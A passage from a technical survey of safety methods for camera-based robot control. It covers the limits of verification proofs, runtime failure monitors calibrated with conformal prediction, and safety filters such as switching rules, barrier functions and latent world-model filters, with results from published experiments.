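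A large $\epsilon$ can also make the theorem useless. The colour world model of Akinwande and colleagues would need an $\epsilon$ that allows changes as large as turning 14 pixels from black to white to include even a typical test image, unless another sun height matched better. Fourteen pixels form a patch of nearly 4 by 4, enough to cover a distant vehicle. No policy could be safe for all such images, because some would hide the obstacle.

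There is a second gap between the simulator and the real world. The road and runway surrogates in the table imitate simulator images, so even a perfect match would not show that the simulator resembles a real road or runway. Habeeb and colleagues cite track studies in which most safe simulated behaviour stayed safe on a real track and most unsafe behaviour could be reproduced there. These results support using simulated scenes to find problems, but they are too weak to extend a safety proof to the real world, because not all of the safe simulated behaviour stayed safe.

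Engineers could test the link to the camera directly by parking the car at many measured distances, recording images in different light, running the policy on each image with a chosen speed as its other input, and checking whether the command lies within the range that the verifier calculated for that state. This involves no dangerous driving, and a single command outside the range shows that the proof does not apply there. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because even if 299 independently chosen images all pass, the rate of violations could still be 1 per cent per image. At that rate, if violations were independent, 63 per cent of five-second approaches, which contain 100 images each, would include at least one. The proof would not cover those approaches, although not every violation would cause a collision.

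Failures found with a surrogate are easier to use than proofs, because an engineer can recreate the starting state in the full simulator, or cautiously on a test track, and see whether the car fails there too.

### The size of the problems solved so far

The braking proofs cover two state variables and images of 32 by 32 pixels. Dividing each of four variables into 100 parts would give 100 million cells. The greyscale benchmark averaged about 0.1 GPU-hours per cell, and at that rate analysing them all would take one GPU about 1,200 years.

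Splitting cells only where it helps reduces the computation needed. Geng and colleagues cut a cell in half along each variable in turn, simulate the robot from the centre of each half, and then split the cell along the variable that changes the commands most. This can pick out variables that a single image doesn't show, such as a cart's speed, which determines where the cart will be in the next image. On the four-variable version of the pole-balancing task, the method left 8 per cent of the starting region undecided, compared with 22 per cent when they split cells along every variable. For a braking car whose brake strength and basic deceleration could also vary, 56 per cent remained undecided after 800 seconds of computing. Both tests covered small starting regions and only 20 steps.

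The policy's memory and the evader's choices would complicate a proof for the pursuit robot of Bajcsy and colleagues, just as they complicate a search. None of the proofs above involves either. An evader that can run at 2.5 metres per second in any direction could be anywhere in a circle 5 metres across after one second, so the range of possible states would widen quickly even with an exact model of the camera.

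## Predicting failure while the robot is running

A runtime monitor computes a risk score from the robot's camera images, and sometimes from the policy's commands, and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. It only has to assess the run in progress, whereas a proof has to cover in advance every image that a model of the camera can produce. Engineers can therefore use monitors on robots that are far too complicated to verify, but they need to know how often the alarm will be wrong.

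### Misses, false alarms and warning time

A *miss* is a failure that happens without an alarm, and the miss rate is the share of failures that the monitor misses. Many papers instead report *recall*, the share of failures it catches. A *false alarm* is an alarm in a run that would have succeeded. *Warning time* is the interval between the alarm and the failure.

A monitor can score perfectly on one or two of these measures and still be useless. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, point out that an alarm that is always on misses nothing. An alarm that never goes off has no false alarms, and one that goes off a hundredth of a second before every collision and at no other time has neither misses nor false alarms, but no robot can stop that quickly. The simulated braking car needs about 14 metres to stop from 15 metres per second,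 so an alarm 10 metres from the obstacle is correct but too late.

Good detection and false-alarm rates can also mislead when failures are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 chases would end in a collision, and a monitor catches 99 of them but raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other chases. It would raise 495 false alarms, so only one alarm in six would be real, and a supervisor might start to ignore the alarms.

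### What a monitor can read

Monitors differ mainly in the evidence they use.

| Evidence | Reason for an alarm | What it can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images | The image is unlike those from training or from successful runs | A wrong command in a familiar scene |
| Disagreement among networks | Several versions of a network give different answers | A mistake that all the versions make |
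| Successive actions | The new plan contradicts the one from a moment ago | A policy that steadily does the wrong thing |
| Task progress | The robot is not getting closer to finishing | A sudden failure |
| Forecast of the proposed action | The predicted result looks like a failure | Results that the forecasting network never learned |

Unfamiliar images often don't make a policy fail. Agia tested a policy trained by imitation on two simulated mobile robots that closed a box together. With boxes of unfamiliar sizes, the policy still succeeded in 41 per cent of runs. Three monitors that compared images with those from earlier successes raised a false alarm in every successful run.

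### Setting the alarm threshold

*Conformal calibration* sets the threshold using examples held out from the monitor's training. These examples must be failures if the aim is to limit how many failures the monitor misses. Suppose engineers want a pursuit robot's monitor to miss at most 10 per cent of collisions, and they have recordings of 19 chases that ended in a collision.

1. For each chase, take the highest risk score that the monitor gave up to one second before the collision.
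2. Sort these $N$ scores from lowest to highest.
3. For a permitted miss rate $\epsilon$, calculate $\epsilon(N+1)$ and round down to a whole number $k$. Here $0.1 \times 20 = 2$.
4. Use the $k$-th lowest score as the threshold. If the lowest three scores are 0.31, 0.44 and 0.47, the alarm goes off at 0.44 or above.

If the next collision comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a ranking of all 20 scores. The monitor misses it only if it takes one of the lowest two, so

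$$\Pr(\text{miss}) \le \frac{k}{N+1} = \frac{2}{20} = 10\%.$$

If the score stops one second before the collision, the bound covers only alarms that leave at least a second to act. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest marking a state several steps before each failure as the unsafe one.

For a 1 per cent bound, $k$ must be at least 1, so $N+1$ must be at least 100, and the engineers need at least 99 held-out failures. With fewer, only an alarm that is always on meets the bound. If the robot fails in 2 per cent of its runs, collecting 99 failures takes about 5,000 runs.

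The bound holds even if the risk score is poor, but the threshold may then have to be so low that many safe runs also trigger warnings. Luo and colleagues found that worse scores led to more false alarms without raising the miss rate. With good scores, their warning systems for drivers and for a grasping robot had false-alarm rates below 1 per cent in many of the set-ups tested.

Engineers can bound false alarms the same way with successful runs, which are much easier to collect. Many monitors for robot arms are calibrated only this way, which doesn't limit how many failures they miss.

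### What the bound averages over

If a monitor with a fixed threshold catches all 99 failures in a test, the usual upper bound on its miss rate is 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The conformal figure of 1 per cent is lower because it is an average over all the sets of 99 failures that the engineers might have collected, and any one set can produce a threshold that is too high. If the threshold is set at the lowest of 99 scores, the monitor's true miss rate has a 37 per cent chance of being above 1 per cent and a 5 per cent chance of being above 3 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that a particular monitor misses at most 1 per cent of failures, engineers need to collect 299 failures.

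The bound also averages over different kinds of failure. If one collision in a hundred happens because a person steps out from behind a tree, a monitor can miss every such collision and still meet a 1 per cent bound. Engineers can calibrate separately for each kind, but then they need 99 examples of each.

Misses may also come in clusters. Luo and colleagues explain that the bound applies to each failure individually, which is enough for a driver who will rarely be in more than one collision. It is less reassuring for a company with a large fleet, because fog on a single morning could make the same monitor miss failures on many vehicles at once.

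All of this assumes that the new failure is *exchangeable* with the recorded ones, meaning that every ordering of the old and new failures is equally likely. A new park can break this assumption if its lighting lowers the risk scores of failures there. An opponent who has learned to hide, or who seeks out situations where the alarm does not go off, can also break it. The new failure is then more likely to rank at the bottom, and recording more failures in the old park does not help. Retraining the policy can have the same effect, because the new policy may fail in different ways.

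In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) use PAC-Bayes theory to bound missed failures and false alarms together. As is usual with this theory, the bounds require new environments to come from the same distribution as the training ones. They tested their failure monitors on a vision-guided drone and a grasping arm.

### A failure detector for the taxiing aircraft

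Chakraborty and colleagues calibrated a monitor to limit how often it missed failures of TaxiNet, the simulated taxiing aircraft, which does not use reinforcement learning. They had already mapped its unsafe states, so they could label images automatically. They picked states and conditions at random, rendered an image for each combination, and labelled it a failure if the aircraft would leave the runway within 10 seconds.

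This gave them 240,000 training images from three runways, in the morning and at night, under clear and overcast skies. They used these to retrain an existing image classifier to estimate the probability that an image leads to failure. Their 120,000 test images came from the evening, a time of day missing from the training set. They also tested the monitor on two runways it had not been trained on.

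A classifier like this would normally raise an alarm at a probability of 50 per cent. Aiming for a recall of 99.5 per cent, the researchers calibrated the threshold on 40,000 further images from the training conditions. This lowered it to 1.9 per cent, so the monitor raises an alarm unless it gives the image a probability of about 98 per cent or more of being safe.

| Evening test | Recall before calibration | Recall after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
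|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all five runways | 98.0% | 99.2% | 94.3% | 89.8% |
| Grant County, training runway, overcast | 96.5% | 98.3% | 96.9% | 94.8% |
| Newark, new runway, clear | 95.3% | 98.1% | 94.9% | 89.0% |
| San Francisco, new runway, clear | 99.4% | 99.9% | 84.8% | 72.3% |

On average, calibration cut the share of failures that the monitor missed from 2.0 to 0.8 per cent, but raised the share of all images it misjudged from 5.7 to 10.2 per cent. At San Francisco, nearly all the errors were false alarms, which affected more than a quarter of the images. At Newark, recall stayed below the 99.5 per cent target. It also fell short on two of the three training runways, although the researchers describe those as meeting it. These shortfalls do not contradict the theory, because evening images are not exchangeable with morning and night ones.

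When the researchers added some images from the test conditions to the calibration set, mean recall rose to 99.5 per cent and accuracy fell to 87.3 per cent. So engineers can restore the bound in a new place, but they must first collect failures there.

An earlier, uncalibrated version had an average recall of only 93.5 per cent and an accuracy of 95.8 per cent. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal describe it in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023). They trained it on the same number of images, with labels from an older grid calculation. The large difference between two such similar monitors is a reason to test each version separately.

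All these percentages are calculated per image, but a supervisor cares about whole runs. The camera takes many images as an aircraft drifts towards the edge, so the monitor may miss one and catch the next. A long safe run also gives the monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. The percentages don't measure how much warning an alarm gives, and some of the labelled failures start so close to the edge that even perfect steering could not prevent them.

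Most of the remaining errors were near the boundary of the unsafe region, where two almost identical images can lead to different outcomes. The monitor also missed failures caused by yellow lines on one of the new runways, because none of the training runways had yellow lines.

### Why a wrong estimate need not cause a failure

A monitor can look for signs that the vision network is wrong, rather than predict whether the aircraft will leave the runway. Chakraborty and colleagues tried three ways of detecting such errors.

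The most direct method was to label an image as a failure whenever the network's estimate was off by more than a set amount. This requires the true position, which the simulator provides. The labels matched the unsafe region poorly at every limit tried, and the steering law explains why. Suppose the aircraft is 3 metres to the right of the centreline and parallel to it, and the network reports 6 metres. The steering angle is then 4.4 degrees instead of 2.2, but the aircraft still turns towards the centreline. Near the edge, a much smaller error in the other direction can delay the turn until there is no room left. Whether an error is dangerous therefore depends on where the aircraft is, and a monitor that measures only the error will raise an alarm in the first case and miss the second.

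They also trained five versions of the vision network from different random starting weights and flagged images on which the estimates varied widely. The networks sometimes disagreed near the middle of the runway when the aircraft was in no danger, and in some unsafe states they all gave similar wrong answers. The result also depended heavily on how much disagreement the researchers allowed before flagging an image.

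The third method, Sketching Curvature, measures how strongly the network's output depends on its weights, and flags images for which this dependence is unlike anything in training. Its predictions came closest to the true unsafe region, but were poor on the left side of the runway.

This comparison somewhat favours the researchers' own monitor, because they judged every method against the same map that supplied the monitor's training labels. They compared the other methods by plotting the states each one flagged, not by calculating recall. Even so, the failure that matters here is leaving the runway, which perception error alone does not predict well.

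### Changing plans and stalled tasks

Robot arms have been the main testing ground for monitors that read actions or progress. Many arm policies plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few, and then plan again, so successive plans overlap in time. Agia compares what two successive plans propose for the same moments. Because these policies draw their plans at random, the method samples many plans each time and measures how much the two distributions differ. It adds up these differences over the run:

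$$\eta = \sum_{i} \hat D\big(\text{plan}_i,\ \text{plan}_{i+1}\big),$$

where $\hat D$ measures the difference between the overlapping parts of two successive plans. The alarm goes off when $\eta$ exceeds the level that 95 per cent of successful runs stay below. On the box-closing task, this caught 99 per cent of the failures that involved erratic behaviour, with false alarms in 6 per cent of successful runs.

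But when the robots steadily did the wrong thing, the same method caught only 44 per cent of failures. Agia therefore added a second monitor, in which a general vision-language model uses a video of the run, a description of the task and the time limit to judge whether the robot is making progress. Together the two monitors caught 93 per cent of these failures, and the false-alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. The vision-language model took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is acceptable when a robot has stalled but too slow when it is about to hit something.

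Agia also tested both on a real robot that pushed a chair. They caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs, but ten failures are too few to rule out a miss rate as high as 26 per cent. Agia notes that the method detects failures as they happen and does not predict them.

In *RoboMonitor*, Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) also use a vision-language model to follow progress, but they trained theirs for this purpose. The model uses the task instruction and the last eight sets of camera images to estimate which phase the task has reached, whether something has failed, and whether the task is complete. Because labelled failures are scarce, they first trained the image-processing part on 25 hours of unlabelled robot recordings to predict how commands would change the images. They then trained the whole monitor on a small set of labelled runs.

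With 52 labelled runs, it identified the phase correctly 93.1 per cent of the time but was poor at recognising failures. Its average precision for failures was 45.9 per cent, where 100 would mean that every failure scored higher than every normal moment. With 100 labelled runs, this rose to 72.0 per cent. Identifying a robot's phase evidently takes fewer labelled runs than recognising its failures.

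In 40 trials on a real two-armed robot that packed reels into a box, the monitor caught 15 of 18 failures, and the robot then recovered from 13 of them. It triggered no unnecessary recoveries. With 3 misses in 18, the true miss rate could be as high as 38 per cent. Each judgement took 0.18 to 0.2 seconds.

### Forecasting what an action will cause

A scene can look normal while the next action is about to ruin it. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, therefore combine a detector that scores the current image with a predictor that scores the likely result of the proposed action. The detector learns from whole runs, for which the researchers know only whether the robot succeeded. In a successful run the target risk is 0 throughout. In a failed run of $T$ steps, it rises steadily:

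$$y_t = \frac{t}{T-1}.$$

This way, the researchers don't have to mark when each failure began. The rising target is only a rough guide, but it worked better than labelling every image in a failed run as a failure, which made the detector raise alarms very late.

The predictor takes the detector's short numerical summary of the current image and, for most of the policies, the next ten proposed actions. It predicts what the summary will be after those actions, and the detector's final layer turns this prediction into a risk score. The alarm goes off if either this score or the detector's score for the current image passes its own threshold. In a test of whether the actions mattered, replacing them with actions from another run of the same task lowered the predictor's balanced accuracy from 0.764 to 0.665. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes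 without an alarm, so guessing would give 0.5.

Liu and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated arms running OpenVLA and π0, two general-purpose policies that follow written instructions. They give full counts for one training run, with a false-alarm target of 15 per cent for each score. With OpenVLA, the predictor caught 17 failures that the detector missed, and the detector caught 4 that the predictor missed. Combining the two also combined their false alarms, which affected 28 per cent of successful runs with OpenVLA but only 3 per cent with π0.

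They measured warning time relative to the start of each failure, which another AI model estimated from the images. Across several thresholds, the monitor's alarms came before that point by an average of 8 per cent of the run's length for OpenVLA and 4.5 per cent for π0, excluding the failures it missed.

On a real two-armed robot, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.71 for folding cloth to 0.90 for stacking plates, with 40 test runs for each task. The alarms did not interrupt the robot, so the researchers could see how every run ended and count false alarms. The detector took about 10 milliseconds, and the predictor added about 14 milliseconds to the policy's computing time.

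The monitor did worse on unfamiliar tasks. When the researchers trained it on seven simulated tasks and tested it on three others, balanced accuracy fell to 0.68, compared with 0.77 on familiar ones. It fell even though they had recalibrated the thresholds using successful runs of the new tasks.

Other researchers train a world model only on successful runs and treat its uncertainty as a warning of failure. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a two-armed robot that plugged in cables in a data centre. The world model takes images from the gripper cameras, joint readings and recent commands, and predicts a range of possible next observations, which is wider when the model is more uncertain. In one recording, uncertainty rose sharply before the robot dropped a cable, while its grip still looked firm.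 Uncertainty also rose during several harmless attempts to grab a cable, because such attempts were rare in the training data.

On average, this monitor classified 95.1 per cent of failures and 87.9 per cent of normal runs correctly, but the test set had only nine failures and seven normal runs. Comparing the model's prediction with what happened caught fewer failures, 87.5 per cent. The researchers suggest that a prediction can be right by chance even in a situation that is new to the model. A technician steered this robot remotely, so the result shows that the monitor can detect trouble in the robot's movements, but not that it can predict the failures of a learned policy.

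| Monitor and robot | Failures caught | False alarms | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agia, real robot pushing a chair | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 seconds into the run on average |
| Ajith and colleagues, real arms packing reels | 15 of 18 | None in 40 trials | No warning time given |
| Liu and colleagues, simulated arm with OpenVLA | 62 of 75 | 21 of 75 | On average 8% of the run before the failure began |
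| Liu and colleagues, simulated arm with π0 | 51 of 60 | 3 of 90 | On average 4.5% of the run before the failure began |
| Ward and colleagues, real arms steered by a person | 95.1% of 9 | 12.1% of 7 | No average warning time given |

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) applies a similar idea to surgical robots. Its world model predicts how a short stretch of movement should end, and a monitor compares this with the actual result. With wrist-camera images, the monitor caught more failures than rival methods on four tasks with twenty kinds of failure. *Foresight* (2026) describes a monitor for long tasks, and warns that large world models may be too slow for agile robots that need fast control. Liu and colleagues report that each of the *Foresight* monitor's judgements takes about 0.18 seconds on a powerful data-centre processor.

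### What carries over to pursuit

Most of the policies in these arm tests learned manipulation by imitation, and none of the tests involved a chase. The calibration method carries over directly because the ranking argument does not depend on how the policy learned. Feldman and colleagues state that their version covers policies trained by imitation or reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning makes failures easier to collect, since the simulator used for training can run the finished policy until it has collided 99 times. The bound then applies only to collisions in that simulator. Collecting 99 real collisions with people would be irresponsible, so Feldman and colleagues instead have an observer stop any run that looks unsafe, and they count each stop as a failure. Their method works with as few as 25 stops, although the lowest miss rate it can then guarantee is 1 in 26, or about 4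 per cent. The guarantee also covers only situations that the observer would have stopped, so the monitor will probably miss any danger that the observer tends to overlook.

The evidence that arm monitors use is harder to transfer to pursuit. Agia's method compares successive plans where they overlap, so it cannot be applied to the pursuit policy of Bajcsy and colleagues, which issues only one speed and turning rate at a time. Liu and colleagues could not apply the method to OpenVLA for the same reason. A sudden change of command is also often the correct response to an evader that has just swerved, so it does not reliably indicate failure.

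Progress is easier to define. On open ground, the Berkeley robot should close the gap by at least half a metre per second when it runs straight at the evader. If the gap stays the same for several seconds, either the policy is doing badly or the evader is faster than expected. But the monitor needs its own measurement of the distance. When the fixed-wing drone of van Hamersveld and colleagues chased the wrong object, its log of estimated distance looked normal, so a progress monitor using that log would not have raised an alarm.

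A monitor that flags unfamiliar images would probably raise many false alarms in a new park, because the Berkeley policy receives only the evader's estimated position. Unfamiliar trees affect the policy only if they confuse the detector that supplies that position. The monitor could also easily miss a person hiding in a familiar place.

Forecasting seems the most promising approach for collisions, because only the next second or so matters. But the forecast has to include the evader's movements as well as the robot's, and the monitor has to be fast. Ajith and colleagues' monitor takes 0.2 seconds, during which a robot moving at 3 metres per second travels 0.6 metres, two-thirds of the Berkeley robot's capture distance. Liu and colleagues' detector takes 10 milliseconds, during which the same robot travels 3 centimetres.

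An evader who knows about the monitor is the hardest case for any of these methods. Xie and colleagues' adapted umbrella got past a detector that had caught most of the basic deceptions. Similarly, a miss rate calibrated on ordinary evaders could rise sharply against one who knows about the monitor. Testers could measure this by freezing both the policy and the monitor, then training an evader that is rewarded only when the policy fails without triggering an alarm.

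## Overriding an unsafe action

A runtime monitor raises an alarm, but something else has to act on it. A *safety filter* checks each command before the robot carries it out, and corrects or replaces any it classifies as unsafe. It can check commands from a policy trained by reinforcement learning or imitation, or from a person steering by remote control, because it uses only the command and the situation.

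### The switching rule

The simplest filter either lets a command through or hands the robot to a *backup policy*, a simpler behaviour such as braking. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, state the rule in a form that they take from work by Thomas Gurriet and colleagues in 2020. A state is *recoverable* if the backup policy, starting there, keeps the robot out of the failure set and brings it within a fixed number of steps to a condition in which it can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of recoverable states, $f(s,\hat u)$ the state that would follow the proposed command $\hat u$, and $\pi_b$ the backup policy, the robot carries out

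$$u = \begin{cases}\hat u & \text{if } f(s,\hat u)\in\mathcal{C},\\ \pi_b(s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the policy commands no braking when the simulated car is 15 metres from the obstacle and moving at 15 metres per second, then one step later the car would be 14.25 metres away and moving at 14.87 metres per second. It would need 14.32 metres to stop, which is more than the distance left. The filter therefore overrides the command and brakes fully. After that step the car is still 14.25 metres away, but it is moving at 14.60 metres per second and needs only 13.81 metres to stop.

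This rule keeps the robot safe forever if it starts in a recoverable state. When the filter accepts a command, the next state is recoverable because the filter has checked it. When it rejects one, the backup policy moves the robot one step along a path that was already known to be safe, and the rest of that path is still available. The argument doesn't depend on how good the learned policy is. It requires the filter to predict the next state correctly and identify exactly which states are recoverable, and a camera-based robot usually can't do either.

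### What the backup can do

The choice of backup determines which states are recoverable. If the car's backup braked at half strength, the car would need about 22 metres instead of 14.6 to stop from 15 metres per second, and the filter would have to intervene much earlier.

A ground robot can usually end its backup by standing still, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so its backup must be something it can continue indefinitely, such as circling. At 15 metres per second and a bank angle of 45 degrees, the circle has a radius of about 23 metres. The aircraft is recoverable only while it can reach a clear circle of that size, and the guarantee no longer holds if another aircraft flies into the circle. In the flights of van Hamersveld and colleagues, the backup was a human pilot.

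The backup also needs reliable information. Full braking needs no camera, but a backup that steers using the same camera as the policy may fail for the same reason the policy does.

### Slowing the taxiing aircraft

Chakraborty and colleagues connected their failure detector for TaxiNet, the simulated taxiing aircraft, to two backups. One keeps the steering law but replaces the vision network's estimates with noisy position and heading readings, like those a satellite receiver might supply. This greatly reduced the set of starting states from which the aircraft leaves the runway, though they give no figure.

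The other backup slows the aircraft by 0.01 metres per second each time the detector flags an image, and may eventually bring it to a stop. The share of starting states that lead off the runway fell by 42 per cent, from 25.75 to 14.83 per cent. Running the detector slowed the control loop from 33 to 25 cycles per second.

This backup slows the aircraft very gently. At 25 images per second, an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second needs 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop, even if the detector flags every image. The reachability calculation covers only 10 seconds, so some of the improvement may come from aircraft that still leave the runway, but later.

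The result is probably also too favourable, because the model of the aircraft sets the turning rate independently of the speed, so a slower aircraft turns more tightly. The turning rate of a real aircraft steered by its nose wheel falls as it slows, so it follows much the same curve for the same steering angle. Slowing down would still give the vision network more images per metre and the aircraft a chance to stop, but the 42 per cent figure may not hold for a real aircraft.

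### Filters that work on latents

TaxiNet's detector needed a map of unsafe states, which came from a simulator and equations of motion. Nobody has such equations for an open bag of sweets that a robot arm is about to lift. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore carry out the safety analysis inside a world model. Their *latent safety filter* works in four steps:

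1. An encoder turns the current camera images into a latent $z$.
2. The world model predicts the next latent, $\hat f(z,\hat u)$, for the proposed command.
3. A value network estimates how close the robot will come to failure from there, even if it does its best to avoid it.
4. If the value is too low, the backup policy takes over.

The value network learns from images that people have labelled as showing a failure or not. A classifier trained on these labels gives each latent a margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative for failures. The value then follows the rule

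$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_{u} V\big(\hat f(z,u)\big)\Big\}.$$

A negative value means that failure is unavoidable, for example when the bag has tipped so far that the sweets will slide out whatever the arm does. The equation is almost the same as the one used to search for TaxiNet's failures, except that the maximum selects the safest command at each step instead of using the policy's command. Reinforcement learning inside the world model trains both the value network and a policy that tries to choose the safest commands, and this policy becomes the backup.

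The project page for *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* describes three tests. One used a simulated car that can steer but not stop. After training on 2,000 random drives, the filter classified states as safe or unsafe with an F1 score of 0.982 against an exact calculation, where 1 would mean no errors. In another, a simulated arm had to pick up green blocks without knocking over red ones. With the filter, the arm could still do its task and was safer than two learned policies, one of which had trained with penalties for knocking blocks over.

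In the third test, a person steered a real arm to lift an open bag of sweets, and the filter overrode movements that would have spilled them. It also worked with bags of other colours and against other backgrounds. One or two sweets sometimes still fell out because the cameras cannot show where they lie inside the bag. A more serious spill happened when the bag's open end was out of view of both cameras.

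A learned backup is also less reliable than full braking. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) tested the same type of filter on a similar simulated car. The learned backup succeeded from 90.8 per cent of 250 starting states in which a perfect driver could have avoided the obstacle. A backup that received the car's exact position and heading succeeded from 96.0 per cent. The switching rule's guarantee holds only if the backup succeeds from every state that the filter treats as recoverable.

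### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

Switching can make a robot useless. If the backup holds the bag still every time the policy tries to lift it, nothing spills and the arm never finishes. An alternative is to change the command as little as possible. A *control barrier function* $B$ measures the safety margin, and the filter picks the command closest to the policy's that satisfies

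$$B(s_{t+1}) \ge \alpha\,B(s_t), \qquad 0 \le \alpha < 1.$$

With $\alpha = 0.85$, the margin can shrink by at most 15 per cent per step, so the filter starts making small corrections well before the last moment. For the braking car, $B$ can be the distance to the obstacle minus the distance needed to stop. The table gives the braking command each filter would apply at 15 metres per second if the policy commanded no braking.

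| Distance to obstacle | Safety margin | Switching filter | Barrier filter, $\alpha=0.85$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 m | 3.4 m | 0 | 0 |
| 17 m | 2.4 m | 0 | 0.28 |
| 16 m | 1.4 m | 0 | 0.57 |
| 15 m | 0.4 m | 1 | 0.87 |

This requires a margin that changes gradually. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) explain why earlier latent filters do not provide one in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*. A classifier trained on yes-or-no labels gives nearly the same score to all safe latents, and the score drops abruptly at the failure set. The value network inherits this shape, so it rates almost every command as equally safe until it is too late for a small correction. It was also trained mostly with the cautious backup policy, so it is unreliable for commands the task policy proposes.

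To fix this, they penalise steep changes in the margin during training, which requires no extra labels, and train the value network on movements from both policies. During execution, the filter scores thousands of candidate commands, keeps those that satisfy the inequality and chooses the one closest to the policy's command. If none qualifies, the backup policy takes over. Scoring 7,600 candidates takes about 10 milliseconds.

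They tested this on the bag of sweets, using a camera-based policy trained by imitation on both safe and unsafe demonstrations. They ran 20 trials from each of three starting arrangements.

| Filter | Spilled | Safe but did not lift the bag | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, classifier margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, gradual margin | 0% | 20% | 80% |

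The switching filter prevented every spill, but the arm stalled instead. With the barrier filter and its gradual margin, the arm succeeded in most of those trials. Its 80 per cent success rate is an average over three very different arrangements. The arm succeeded every time from two of them but in only 40 per cent of trials from the third, where the corrections sometimes moved it into positions that its policy had not learned to handle. If future lifts resembled this mixture of arrangements, no spills in 60 trials would give an upper bound of about 5 per cent on the spill rate. There is no formal guarantee, because the latents, the predictions and the values are all learned.

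In a simulated car test, the barrier filter's average override was reportedly 45 per cent smaller than that of a switching filter with the new gradual margin. That switching filter made larger overrides than the older switching filter did. Compared with the older one, the barrier filter's average override was about 27 per cent smaller.

### Setting a constraint with a picture

These filters learn one definition of failure in advance. With Agrawal and colleagues' filter, a user instead shows the robot a picture of an outcome to avoid, and the filter compares the latent of that picture with the latents it predicts. During training, any image from the robot's recordings could serve as the forbidden outcome. Conformal calibration on labelled pairs of images sets how similar a situation must be to the picture to count as a failure, so users can make the filter more or less cautious without retraining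 it.

On the simulated car, the adjustable backup succeeded from 92.4 per cent of the recoverable starts, about the same as the version trained for a single obstacle. Measuring similarity directly in the world model's latents worked less well, at 83.6 per cent, so the researchers added a small network trained to emphasize the relevant positions. On a real arm that swept small objects across a table, the objects were too close to the forbidden place in fewer than 2 per cent of recorded states. The method handles only constraints that resemble images in the training recordings, and training the comparison requires measured positions.

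### When the latent leaves out the hazard

A latent filter can react only to information the encoder keeps. If the encoder maps a safe state and an unsafe state to the same latent, any filter built on that latent will treat them the same way and be wrong about one of them. A better classifier cannot fix this, because its input is identical in both cases.

Information about a hazard can be missing from the camera images or lost in the encoder. The open end of the bag was not in the camera images, so no encoder could have recovered it. In other cases the image shows the hazard but the encoder drops it, because world models learn to predict the next latent and may do that well without representing every obstacle. Adding a second encoder can recover the information that the first one drops.

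Mootz and colleagues propose a way to measure the problem from recorded *transitions*, each consisting of a situation, an action and whether the backup could still prevent a failure afterwards. They group similar latents and actions into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazardous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell can only accept or refuse the whole cell. If 30 of 100 safe transitions share cells with hazardous ones, the filter must refuse those 30 to refuse every hazardous transition, but it need not refuse any other safe ones.

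The researchers tested three filter designs on a simulated ball that a planner steers through a U-shaped maze. The filter receives the ball's position and speed directly, but a randomly placed block appears only in the camera image. When the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes. Conformal calibration set each filter's allowed miss rate at 2 per cent of hazards. They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, so the same action is safe in one scene and hazardous in the other.

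| Use of the safety labels | Overlap | Scene pairs told apart | Block hazards missed | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier added to the world model's latent | 96–97% | 0% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| Labels added to the world model's training | 94–96% | 10% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained on labels alone | 44–46% | 86% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

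The world model's ordinary latent contained almost no information about the block, although the block was in the images. Its filter still missed only about 2 per cent of all hazards, because most hazards were walls, which the ball's position reveals. A tester who checked only the overall miss rate would not have noticed that the filter could not detect the block.

Without a filter, the ball reached 72 per cent of the reachable goals, but 48 per cent of all runs ended in a collision. With the separate-encoder filter, the ball reached as many goals, and collisions fell to 7 per cent. The other two filters allowed fewer collisions still, mainly because they often stopped the ball before it had gone far.

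The separate encoder also had a different architecture from the world model's encoder and a much shorter latent, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from training on safety labels alone. The overlap depends on the number of cells. With twice as many, it fell to 37 per cent for the separate encoder and about 85 per cent for the ordinary latent, so it is useful for comparing latents at the same resolution but not for describing a single latent on its own. A trained classifier can separate safe and hazardous transitions within a cell, as the filters in the table did.

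### Missed hazards and needless refusals

Any filter with an adjustable threshold can miss fewer unsafe actions only by raising more false alarms. The same experiment shows how quickly false alarms increase as the permitted miss rate falls.

| Permitted misses | Safe actions refused, ordinary latent | Safe actions refused, separate encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 4% |
| 10% | 11% | 7% |
| 2% | 30% | 16% |
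| 1% | 40% | 21% |
| 0.2% | 67% | 28% |

The encoder makes no difference at the loosest setting, but a better latent representation matters when the filter must miss few unsafe actions, which is when people most need a filter.

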